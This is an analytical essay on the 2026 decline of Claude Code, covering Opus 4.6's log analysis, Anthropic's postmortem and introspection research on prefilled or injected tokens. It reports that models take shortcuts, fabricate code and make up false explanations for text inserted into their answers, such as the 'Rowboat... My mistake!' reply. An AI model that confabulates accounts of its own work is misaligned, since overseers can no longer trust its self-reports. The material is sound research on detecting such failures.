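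The logs came from four programming projects and covered 30 January to 1 April 2026. They contained 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. Opus 4.6 compared an early period it called good with a later one it called degraded.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
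| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Reversals such as "oh wait" per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Uses of "simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Claude Code had stopped showing the thinking by 12 March, so Opus 4.6 estimated its length from the signature, a string of characters that stays in the log with each thinking block even when the text is hidden. In 7,146 blocks that had both, signature length closely tracked text length (correlation 0.971). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

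Opus 4.6 concluded that reduced thinking had caused the decline. It argued that a model with less room to think edits without reading, stops early and takes the easiest fix. It wrote that the decline "correlates precisely" with the hiding of the thinking, and that Anthropic seemed to be rationing thinking according to how busy its servers were. It asked Anthropic to disclose how much thinking users were getting and to sell a tier with a guaranteed amount.

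### Errors in the analysis

Some of these conclusions conflict with the report's own figures. The estimated median length of the thinking was 560 characters on 1 to 5 March, when nearly all of it was visible, and 600 after 12 March, when none was, so hiding the thinking did not make it shorter. Most of the shortening had happened in February.

The evidence for rationing is also weak. Opus 4.6 compared the median signature length at different hours of the day. Before 8 March, the highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times. But the later figure depends on the 1am hour, which had only 13 blocks. Excluding that hour and the 6am hour, which had 50, brings the ratio back to 2.6. The text also gives 5pm as the worst hour, although its table has lower values at 7pm and 9pm.

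Another figure comes from a "stop hook", a script that runs when Claude is about to end its turn. Vanik's version searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and made Claude carry on if it found one. The hook fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Opus 4.6 also wrote that the hook had been unnecessary in the good period and that Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident. The lack of earlier firings may therefore mean little, because he had not yet written the script. The total of 173 also does not match the breakdowns, since the five categories of phrases add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

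The report also gives an 80-fold increase in requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while Vanik wrote about the same number of prompts in both months. But he wrote 5,608 prompts in February, and each one normally needs at least one request, so the February request count must be incomplete. The estimated February cost of $345, which Opus 4.6 compared with $42,121 for March, must be incomplete too. The report describes the January data as incomplete, but not the February data.

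Vanik had also changed the way he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he moved to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Agents started by other agents made about a quarter of the March requests. If one agent reads the files and another makes the edits, an edit can look uninformed when it is not. The early period also had far fewer edits, about 1,200 (calculated from the report's percentages) compared with about 15,000 in the later one.

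The ratio of reads to edits is still the best evidence in the report. It is a simple count that fell by 70% and stayed low for weeks, but it can't identify the cause of the decline on its own. In September 2025, the Hacker News commenter pqdbr had complained that Claude made up method calls and no longer read its context "unless you force it to", and nobody has linked that episode to a cut in thinking.

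### Cherny's replies

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the issue and copied his answer to StanAngeloff's Hacker News thread *Issue*. He wrote that the change hid the thinking without reducing it, and saved time because Claude Code no longer had to wait for summaries of the thinking. He suggested that Claude, finding no thinking in the logs, might not have realised that it was still thinking. That suggestion was only partly fair to Opus 4.6, which had recognised that the thinking was hidden and tried to estimate its length.

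The use of summaries also complicates the estimate. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the API returns only a summary of the thinking of Claude 4 models, and the way it summarises may change. The 2,200 characters of early February were therefore probably the length of a summary, and a shorter one could mean either that the model thought less or that Anthropic had changed the summaries.

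Cherny confirmed two changes that could have affected how long the model thought. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets the length of its thinking on each turn. On 3 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, a setting for how much thinking the model does, from high to medium. Cherny attributed the issue mainly to this default and closed it, advising users to set the effort to high.

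Users objected that this did not help them. One of them, JamesSwift, had always used high effort and had noticed a decline around 20 March, when Claude invented most of a long code that identifies a version of a program. Cherny read five of his conversations and, posting as bcherny, confirmed that every request had asked for high effort. He wrote that the turns on which Claude made things up "had zero reasoning emitted", while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He blamed adaptive thinking for assigning too little reasoning to some turns.

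This supported the report's main idea, that too little thinking leads to bad work, but not its claim that thinking was deliberately rationed. Five conversations from one user cannot show how common the problem was. Cherny also had a record of how much reasoning the model had produced on each turn, which neither the user nor Claude had during the work.

### The postmortem of April 2026

On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. All three changes were in the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, history and tools, so they were not faults in how the model was served.

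The first was the lower default effort. The postmortem dates it to 4 March, a day later than Cherny did. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was "slightly" less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, though richardjennings wrote in StanAngeloff's thread that he hadn't known about it until the quality "nosedived". Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

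The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude's earlier thinking normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it did something. After a period of inactivity, the server discards its stored results for the conversation and has to process the text again. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided to delete old thinking once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug made the software delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of thinking.

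Suppose Claude decides on one turn not to use a library because it breaks a test. Two turns later, the code without the library is still in the conversation, but the reason is gone, and Claude may well put the library back. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning for the current task. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug and fixed it on 10 April.

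The third change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write long answers, so on 16 April, the day of its release, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested each version on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

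Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and quoted one who appreciated the postmortem's explanation but did not fully trust it.

### How much the report got right

The postmortem confirms that Anthropic made Claude Code worse by lowering a setting that controls thinking. Opus 4.6 had reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic admitted the mistake. But the dates match less closely than this suggests. The table lists the changes alongside the report's weekly count of files read per edit.

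| Week beginning (2026) | Files read per edit | Change that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; hiding of the thinking begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All thinking hidden |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that deleted earlier thinking |
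| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The ratio had already fallen from 6.3 to about 3 before the first change the postmortem describes. (The 21.8 comes from only a few days, because the logs begin on 30 January.) The lower effort can explain at most the smaller decline that followed. The deletion bug overlaps with only the last week of the data, and the instruction about length was added two weeks after the logs end.

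Adaptive thinking fits the February drop better, but the postmortem does not list it as a cause. The drop could also have come from a change in Vanik's work. A developer's blog post, *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), had relied on Cherny's explanation of the five conversations, but after the postmortem it treated that explanation as unconfirmed. It suggested that the deletion bug or the lower default might have caused the missing reasoning, or that Cherny's first idea had not held up.

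The lower default cannot explain JamesSwift's bad turns, since his requests asked for high effort. The deletion bug is also unlikely to explain his first example, which he dated to 20 March, six days before the bug. Cherny's explanation therefore remains plausible for at least some of the bad turns. *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions a user who turned adaptive thinking off and saw no fabrications in 20 hours of work, but used 30% to 40% more tokens. That is one person's experience, without a comparison group.

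Opus 4.6 measured a real change in behaviour and blamed a plausible cause, but it was wrong about the hiding and had little evidence for rationing. Human analysts made similar mistakes. *Thinking Depth Regression* first attributed fast-draining usage limits to a change in how long Anthropic stored processed text, but the postmortem later indicated that the deletion bug was probably responsible. Its developer concluded that "specific causal stories were overfit to accurate behavioral data", a criticism that also applies to Opus 4.6's report.

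### "I rushed this and it shows"

The logs also preserve explanations that Claude gave during the work. These can be sorted by the cause they name.

| Cause | What Claude wrote |
|---|---|
| Laziness | An answer was "lazy and wrong", because it had tried to dodge a problem in a code generator |
| Haste | "I rushed this and it shows" |
| Carelessness | It was "being sloppy" |

The report calls these admissions "unprompted", but also says they came after the user had corrected Claude. Each one begins with "You're right", so the user had already told Claude that something was wrong. Claude may also have taken some of its wording from the user, whose prompts used "lazy" about twice as often after 8 March. As the weeks went on, Claude's admissions rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 tool calls, but the user's interruptions also rose, from 0.9 to 11.4. Claude may have admitted more errors only because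 the user corrected it more often.

These answers may describe the work fairly. Claude had avoided a hard problem and could see this by rereading its code. But the answers do little to explain why it did so, because a model with normal settings could also take a shortcut and call it lazy when corrected. "I rushed" comes closest to what Anthropic later admitted, since lower effort means less thinking. But Claude did not mention a setting, and it could have written the same sentence however much it had thought.

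When people asked about the decline in general, Claude could be more specific. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the complaints, and Claude answered that Anthropic had made "real configuration changes that objectively reduced default thinking depth". This was correct, but Cherny had already posted publicly about the effort setting on X in early March. If Claude searched the web, it could have found the answer that way, as Moorhead could have himself.

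In a personal note added to its report, Opus 4.6 wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not." It said that it did not feel the thinking budget as a constraint and did not notice its evasive phrases until the hook fired. It ended the note by asking to have its ability to think restored.

These sentences fit how the report was made. Introspection here means a report that depends on the internal state it describes. Opus 4.6 counted tool calls and measured signatures in files, and another company's model could have done the same with those files. Its conclusion about reduced thinking is therefore no evidence of introspection, even though it was partly right. Its statement that it cannot tell from the inside is also weak evidence, because that is another claim about its internal state, and Opus 4.6 wrote it after concluding from the logs that its thinking had been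 cut. To test the statement, someone would have to vary the effort setting without telling the model and ask it to guess the setting.

### Which of the three causes Claude could read

Claude could read the instruction about length, which was in the system prompt in plain English on every turn. A user who asked in those four days why the answers were so short could have received an accurate reply. Claude would have had much more trouble knowing that the instruction also harmed the code. If the evaluation's normal score was 80% and the drop was 3 percentage points, detecting the drop would take about 2,800 questions per version, according to the earlier formula for comparing two groups. Claude had one conversation, and Anthropic's engineers, who had written the instruction, missed the effect for weeks.

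In the report, Opus 4.6 treated its growing use of "simplest" as a sign of shallow thinking, but it may have been repeating another part of its prompt. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes Claude Code's instructions as including wording like "Return the simplest working solution". Telling which explanation is right would require knowing when Anthropic added that wording.

The effort level reached the API as a request parameter. Anthropic has not said whether the server turns it into text that the model can read. Claude Code can open files on the user's computer, so Claude could in principle have looked up a setting stored there. It would then have known the current level, but not that Anthropic had changed the default or how much difference the change made.

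After the bug deleted its reasoning, Claude could still see its earlier edits and messages, and it might have noticed that the reasons for them were gone. But the same gap would appear if it had not thought on those turns, which adaptive thinking allows, or if the software had deleted old thinking once, as Anthropic intended. The conversation alone does not show which of these happened, so Claude needed the program's code to find the bug. During its investigation, Anthropic gave two models the faulty change to review, along with the related code. Opus 4.6, which had worked under the bug for two weeks, did not find it. Opus 4.7 did, but Anthropic released that model six days after fixing the bug.

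## What trace each fault leaves for the model to read

The serving faults of summer 2025 gave Claude less evidence than the changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. In 2026, the instruction about length was in the prompt, and the deletion bug left gaps in the conversation. But when a load balancer misrouted a request or a server dropped the most likely token in 2025, nothing in the text recorded it.

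### How a fault can reach a self-report

The server computes each next-token distribution from the weights and the text so far, even when Claude writes about itself. The weights stayed the same throughout August 2025, so a fault could inform Claude's report only by changing the text Claude read or the activations the server computed from it. If a fault changed neither, Claude would have described itself the same way as without the fault, apart from chance differences.

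A fault can also change the model's report without giving the model any information about the fault. Suppose a user asks, "Are you working normally?", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1. If the compiler fault drops the most likely token, the server outputs "No". The fault caused this true answer, but the same fault could make Claude deny that Paris is the capital of France.

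In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions that exclude such accidents. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must stay inside the model, so a report that the model could infer from its own earlier output does not count. The model must also register the state internally, rather than simply produce a word that the state makes more likely. The accidental "No" is accurate but fails this last condition.

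A newer Claude model trained on Anthropic's postmortem could describe all three faults correctly while running on a server with none of them, so its report would not depend on a fault being present. Lindsey gives the similar example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to.

A report of a fault can include claims that something is wrong, what kind of fault it is (such as the server drawing a bad token), and what caused it (such as a bug in Google's compiler). A model might have grounds for one of these claims but not the others. In experiments described in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model seemed to form a guess about what researchers had altered only after it had detected the alteration. The table shows what trace each 2025 fault could have left.

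| Fault | Trace in the text | Trace in the activations | What Claude could have had grounds to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Perhaps weaker answers, but nothing distinctive | Probably altered throughout the conversation | At most, that something was wrong |
| Output corruption | A token that clearly does not fit | Unknown, because Anthropic has not said where the fault acted | That something was wrong, and roughly what |
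| Missing top token | A plausible second choice, or what looks like a slip | The same as if chance had picked that token | Almost nothing from one token |

None of the three traces supports a claim about the cause. The compiler setting that allowed extra precision appears in Anthropic's code and the compiler's, which users' conversations don't contain. The 16% of requests that were misrouted is a share of all Sonnet 4 requests in one hour, and a single conversation contributes only a few of those.

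### No healthy run to compare with

A misrouted request contains the same text as a correctly routed one. It is still conjecture that the long-context servers stretched the scale of word positions, but if they did, the activations would have differed throughout from those on a standard server. An engineer could find the difference by running the prompt on both kinds of server and comparing the activations, but Claude had only one run and so had nothing to compare it with.

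In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) compressed the weights of four open models from 16 bits per number to 8 or 4, and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart. The classifier was right almost every time when it used the activations at the last token of a prompt, starting with the first compressed layer. When it used the text of the answers, it was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The models themselves could not reliably report whether they had been compressed, even though their activations contained a clear trace of it.

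The researchers then trained models to judge the text of answers. These models picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time when shown one answer from each version side by side, but identified the version behind a single answer only about 38% of the time. Compression alters the weights and misrouting did not, so these percentages do not carry over to Claude. But in a misrouted conversation, both the user and Claude also had only a single answer, with no other version to compare it to.

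If a conversation moved from a correct server to a wrong one, Claude could have compared its later answers with the earlier, better ones. Sticky routing made such moves less common, and when one did happen, Claude would have had trouble telling whether the wrong server, context rot or a harder task had caused the decline.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The study disturbed the activations of a single sentence and asked eight open models whether the sentence had been disturbed. Most models answered yes more often as the disturbance grew, even with no second sentence for comparison, and none answered yes more than 12.6% of the time when there was no disturbance. The models found it much harder to name the type of disturbance, which again separates detecting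 a problem from identifying it.

So a model can sometimes notice altered activations without a healthy copy of the same text. However, the researchers disturbed only one sentence and left the rest of the prompt alone, including the question, so the models could have noticed the contrast. A long-context server processed the whole conversation in the same way, so no part of it would have stood out. The lack of contrast may be why compressed models did so much worse at reporting their state, though the two experiments also differed in the kind and strength of the alteration.

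### An odd word without an author

The Thai greeting in an English answer is the clearest trace any of the faults left. Once the server has sampled the greeting, it becomes part of the text Claude reads when computing the next token. Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge that a word in its answer is out of place. It could work out from the text what it would have said, or it could compare the word with the prediction it computed just before the word appeared. Either way, Claude could reasonably conclude that something had gone wrong.

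Claude could not tell who or what had put the word there. A developer can also write part of Claude's answer in advance, a technique called prefill, and a healthy server very occasionally draws an absurd token by chance. Suppose three conversations have identical text, but a fault inserted the greeting in the first, a developer in the second, and chance in the third. If the fault acted only on the final probabilities, after the model's layers had finished, a healthy server processing the three texts will compute the same activations for all of them, apart from rounding. Claude's account of the greeting therefore cannot depend on which of the three inserted it.

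*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) makes the broader point that a model given another model's conversation history would carry on as if it had written the earlier answers itself.

If the corruption occurred inside the layers instead, the activations at that step would also have been wrong, and Claude might have had a second clue. Anthropic says only that the error occurred "during token generation", which fits both possibilities.

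By strict definitions, a remark about the stray greeting would not be introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) excludes cases in which a model infers an abnormal state from oddities in its earlier output. The remark could still be useful, since a programmer would want Claude to point out a foreign word in a file. But the programmer or another company's model could also have found the word by reading the file.

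### A second choice that looks like a slip

The compiler fault acted after the model's layers had finished. If it dropped "cup" from the sentence about tea, the text continued with "mug", which a server without the fault would have written a quarter of the time. The activations were the same in both cases, so Claude could not have told the fault from ordinary sampling by this one word.

A series of unlikely words would be better evidence, but perhaps not much better. Take the line of Python in which the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 98%. At a temperature of 1 and without top-p, a healthy server leaves the bracket out in 2% of such draws. Suppose the fault struck 1% of draws on an affected server. The bracket would then be missing in

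0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298

or about 3% of draws. In 100 such lines, Claude would find about three errors instead of two, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

To judge how many unlikely words are normal, Claude would also have to know the temperature, which the text does not normally include. The closest studied parallel to a sampling fault is a test of whether a model can work out this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini wrote a plain fact and answered "LOW" at a low temperature, and wrote jumbled imagery and answered "HIGH" at a high one. They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence that Gemini used to make its report.

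Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test with four models from OpenAI and Google, varying the temperature from 0 to 2 and asking for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When the researchers kept only clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models did no better than guessing. The models also judged their own sentences no better than other models judged them.

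Song and colleagues argue that introspection should require an advantage over outsiders. They compare the elephant test to showing a patient a thermometer and asking whether he has a fever. He may answer correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also interprets their results as evidence that the models relied on surface cues available to anyone.

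None of these models was a Claude model, and they had only one short sentence to judge, while a long conversation would contain more evidence. Still, a change from a low to a high temperature affects every token a model samples, whereas the compiler fault occurred only occasionally. A model that cannot detect the larger change from its text is unlikely to detect the smaller one.

### Which server answers the question

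A user who asks "Why are you worse today?" normally asks in the conversation that went wrong. Because routing is sticky, the load balancer probably sends the question to the same server. If the conversation was misrouted, that server still has the unsuitable configuration, and if the server has the output corruption, the diagnosis itself may contain bad tokens. The compiler fault was less predictable because it depended on the batch size. The same server might have sampled tokens wrongly in one answer and correctly in the next.

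What remains of the faulty run depends on whether the server reprocesses the earlier text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the service can reuse stored results if the beginning of the resent conversation exactly matches a recent request. Otherwise it recomputes them. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that stored results expire by default five minutes after their last use.

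These pages describe the current service and do not cover whether servers with different configurations share stored results. If the servers do not share them, a misrouted conversation can continue in one of three ways.

| Where and when the user asks | How the server gets the earlier results | What is left of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same server, soon afterwards | Reuses stored results | The text and the altered activations |
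| Same server, after the stored results expire | Processes the text again | The text and newly computed activations with the same alteration |
| A correctly configured server | Processes the text again | The text only |

On the correct server, Claude can reason about the problem without interference from the fault, but it has the least evidence. If the user opens a new conversation without pasting in the old one, Claude can't see even the earlier text. Switching to another Claude model has a similar effect to changing servers, because each model has its own store and has to process the conversation from the beginning.

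Stored results can preserve a trace that the text lacks. For *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations during the first turn of a conversation, kept the stored results and removed the alteration before asking about it. The model could still detect that something had happened. If they had deleted the stored results and processed the same text again, the model would have had nothing to detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* cautions that a trace can persist in the stored results without the model recognising it.

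### What a confession is worth

Suppose Claude answers the user's question with "Yes, something is wrong with me." How much this should change the user's mind depends on how often Claude would say the same on a healthy server. The rates below are invented except for the 16%, the share of requests misrouted in the worst hour.

| Evidence | Probability of a fault beforehand | Chance of this evidence with the fault | Chance without it | Probability of a fault afterwards |
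|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude says something is wrong | 16% | 85% | 80% | 17% |
| Claude says nothing is wrong | 16% | 15% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Thai character in an English answer | 1% | 1% | 0.001% | 91% |
| No Thai character | 1% | 99% | 99.999% | 0.99% |

The calculation for the first row is:

(0.16 × 0.85) / (0.16 × 0.85 + 0.84 × 0.80) = 0.136 / 0.808 ≈ 0.17

The numerator is the share of all conversations with both the fault and a confession, and the denominator is the share with a confession for any reason. Claude confesses in most conversations, whether faulty or healthy, so the user learns almost nothing from a confession. Even 28 confessions, each from an independent draw on the same server, would raise the probability of a fault only to about 51%.

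A confession rate of 80% on healthy servers is plausible because the question invites agreement. In the logs from 2026, Claude's admissions followed a correction by the user and began with "You're right". If Claude confessed in 5% of healthy conversations and 85% of faulty ones, one confession would raise the probability of a fault from 16% to 76%. An experimenter would therefore need to measure both rates, and confessions collected from bad conversations supply only one.

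The Thai character is rare even when the fault is present, so its absence proves nothing, but it is 1,000 times rarer without the fault. If such characters appeared in 0.01% of healthy answers instead of the assumed 0.001%, perhaps because some users write in two languages, the probability of the fault when one appears would fall from 91% to 50%. Anthropic hasn't published the rate with or without the fault. The character is itself the evidence, so the user doesn't need Claude's opinion.

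### Status pages and logs

Claude can also use evidence from outside its own text and activations. An agent with web access can check Anthropic's status page, and one with file access can read logs, as Opus 4.6 did in 2026. This evidence can lead to a correct diagnosis, but its quality depends on whoever recorded it.

On 31 August 2025, Sonnet 4 could have found a status notice about worse answers from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. It would have found no notice about itself, even during the hour when its requests were misrouted most often. From 9 September it could have read about the routing error, but it could not have learned from that whether the error had affected its current conversation.

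Anthropic could tell Claude which type of server is handling a request by writing it into the prompt. Claude, or anyone else who could see that line, could then report a misrouted request accurately if they also knew which type was right for the request.

An agent could also test the service by sending it questions with known answers, but like an outside tester, it would need a large number of them. The load balancer would route these questions separately from the agent's own conversation, so most of them would probably reach correct servers even if the conversation had not.

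## Experiments that alter a model's output as it writes

Researchers can change a model's text while the model is writing it, or insert text into its earlier answers, and then see how it explains the result. Because they know exactly what they changed, they can check the explanation. Claude's users could not do this in 2025, and outsiders cannot recreate the faults of that August to question Claude about them.

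### Replacing every "the"

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) describes the experiment most like the two token faults. Cetoli asked 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 100 simple questions, such as "what is the capital of Australia?" Whenever a model chose the word "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "canoe" or "scarf", before the model computed the next token, so the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli paired every question with 100 names of everyday objects and with the phrase "Mandela effect", a term for a false memory that many people share, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

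The swap partly resembles both faults. Because the temperature was 0, each "the" was the model's most likely token. The program removed it, as the compiler fault could, and inserted a word that did not fit, as the output corruption did.

Cetoli measured the effect on the following tokens by their surprisal, which is higher for less likely tokens:

s = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave the token just before writing it, and ln is the natural logarithm, so surprisal is measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with 0.5 has 0.69 nats, and one with 0.01 has 4.6 nats. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each swap, leaving out the inserted word, and compared this with the average for the model's undisturbed answer to the same question.

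The average rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. A rise of 0.54 nats would lower a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.52, while a rise of 0.06 would lower it only to 0.85. The models always wrote their most likely token, so the rise means they were on average less certain of their best choice after a swap.

Cetoli takes this to mean that every model registered the swap internally. But replacing "the" with "scarf" would probably make a sentence harder for any language model to continue, even if a person had written the whole sentence. The rise shows that the odd word affected the model's predictions, but not that the model represented the word as someone else's interference.

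### Remarks on the odd word

Three language models then judged the replies by majority vote. They checked separately whether a reply remarked on the odd word, whether it still gave the correct answer, whether it became incoherent or fixated on the word, and whether it stated that a word had been substituted. The table shows six of the 19 models, ordered by the rise in surprisal.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Remarked on the odd word | Still answered correctly | Said a word had been substituted |
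|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 12% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 28% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 32% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 48% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.16 | 45% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 36% | 0.0% |

Across all 19 models, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the word, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been substituted. The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most, and larger models were not clearly better at noticing the swap. The phrase "Mandela effect", a possible hint, raised the share of replies with a remark only from 16% to 22%, and Qwen2.5-72B commented much less often on the phrase than on the ordinary words.

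In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that open models carry an internal signal of how unlikely the latest token was, given their own previous prediction. Changing this signal made the model's next-token distribution more or less spread out. The models could also report that someone had prefilled their answer, but they did so through a different mechanism, which operated only just before they had to judge whether the text was their own. If the models in Cetoli's experiment work the same way, this may explain why an odd word could disturb their predictions without leading to any comment, since nobody asked them about it.

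### "My mistake!"

When the models did explain the odd word, they usually invented an innocent cause. For example, when asked how many days are in a week, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered seven and began another sentence with "The", which the program changed to "Rowboat". The model continued, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!"

Both parts of this explanation are false. The program, not the model, inserted "Rowboat", and it replaces only the word "the", so the model had not been about to write "That's all!" The model could detect from the text that "Rowboat" did not belong there, but it made up the rest, giving the kind of apology a person might make. This is a confabulation, like Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, and here too the researcher had a record that proved it wrong.

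The few replies that the judges counted as naming the substitution are doubtful. In one, Qwen2.5-72B listed "Hammock" as the first day of the week and wrote that it "should be replaced with Sunday", which proposes a correction rather than reporting tampering. In another, Qwen2.5-14B described a replacement but said it was in the user's question. The true share of replies that recognised the interference was therefore probably lower than the published figure.

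### How far this applies to Claude

The models in Cetoli's experiment had at most about 72 billion parameters, since each had to fit on a single 48 GB graphics processor, and several ran with compressed weights. The experiment did not include any Claude models. The three judges were language models from among the 19 tested. Cetoli acknowledges that people should check at least a sample of the judges' verdicts.

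The swap was also much more severe than the 2025 faults. The program replaced nearly every "the" in an answer, and between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the replacement word. Anthropic described the 2025 output corruption as occasional, and Claude could often recover from a single bad token. Repeated errors should be easier to notice, but a model whose answer has become incoherent may be unable to explain what happened.

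The program also interfered with the models' explanations. One model, whose "the" kept turning into "lantern", wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", possibly because the program had also replaced "the" in the explanation. Cetoli reduced this problem by exempting "the" when it came directly after a quotation mark, but a model that left out the quotation marks still could not write the word. The method may therefore account for some of the models' failures to mention the substitution. Claude's occasional bad tokens, by contrast, would have left enough normal text for an accurate report.

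Cetoli tested only conspicuous words. A swap closer to the compiler fault would replace "the" with the model's second choice, perhaps "a" or "its". If models rarely identify the cause when "canoe" appears in the middle of a sentence, they are unlikely to do better with a word that fits.

### An inserted word that Claude disowned

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Lindsey inserted a single word into the answers of nine Claude models, including all five that Anthropic's postmortem lists as affected or possibly affected. Each model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The model typically apologised and called it an accident.

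The model could have judged this by rereading the text or by checking the prediction it had computed just before "bread" appeared. If that prediction was "crooked" or "frame", "bread" would not match it.

To tell these apart, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds the activation pattern for a concept to the model's activations. He kept the written conversation the same but injected "bread" while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before the prefilled answer. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), it even made up a reason, saying it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting.

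If Claude had judged only by the text, the injection should not have changed its answer. The change suggests that Claude compares a word with its stored prediction of what it would say next, which Lindsey calls its prior "intention".

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and added several controls. He injected an unrelated concept to check that the effect did not come from disturbance alone. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect, so the result depended on the model's state before the word appeared. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many of the other models showed it to some degree.

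This does not completely rule out that Claude reread the text. The injection may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, and Claude could then have inferred that "bread" was a natural answer. Lindsey describes a spectrum from rereading the raw text to recalling a finished prediction, and the experiment does not show where Claude falls on it. Anthropic suspects that part of the model compares the stored prediction with the actual word, but calls this mechanism speculative.

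### What such a check would do with a Thai word

Suppose the output corruption puts the Thai greeting after "She poured the tea into the". If the fault changes only the final probabilities, the stored activations still encode "cup" as the predicted next word. If a user then asks whether Claude meant to write the greeting, Claude might honestly answer no, based on its own earlier prediction and not only on the oddness of the text.

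If the fault acts inside the model's layers, the stored activations might already point to the greeting, as they pointed to "bread" after the injection. Claude might then instead accept the greeting as its own choice and invent a reason for it, such as the scene being set in Thailand. Altered activations can therefore hide a fault as well as reveal it. Anthropic has not disclosed which case applied.

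Such a check would find much less evidence of the compiler fault. The stored prediction already includes "mug" as a plausible second choice, so Claude would have little reason to disown the word. A semicolon in place of a closing bracket would be a clearer mismatch with the prediction.

Even a correct denial is little evidence of the cause. Lindsey asked Claude whether it had meant to say "bread" or had said it by accident. Neither was true, because someone else had inserted the word. When Claude apologizes for an accident, it correctly denies intending the word but also takes the blame for a slip it never made, much like in the apology for "Rowboat".

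### Asking Claude whether the text is its own

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models more directly whether someone had inserted any of their earlier text. The study has co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They used only simple choices, such as independent or blockbuster video games, where a model showed a stable preference by giving the same answer to seven rephrasings. They then inserted text that argued for the other side, as part of the model's reasoning, the beginning of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. Afterwards the model had to say whether the earlier text was its own by replying "me" or "not me".

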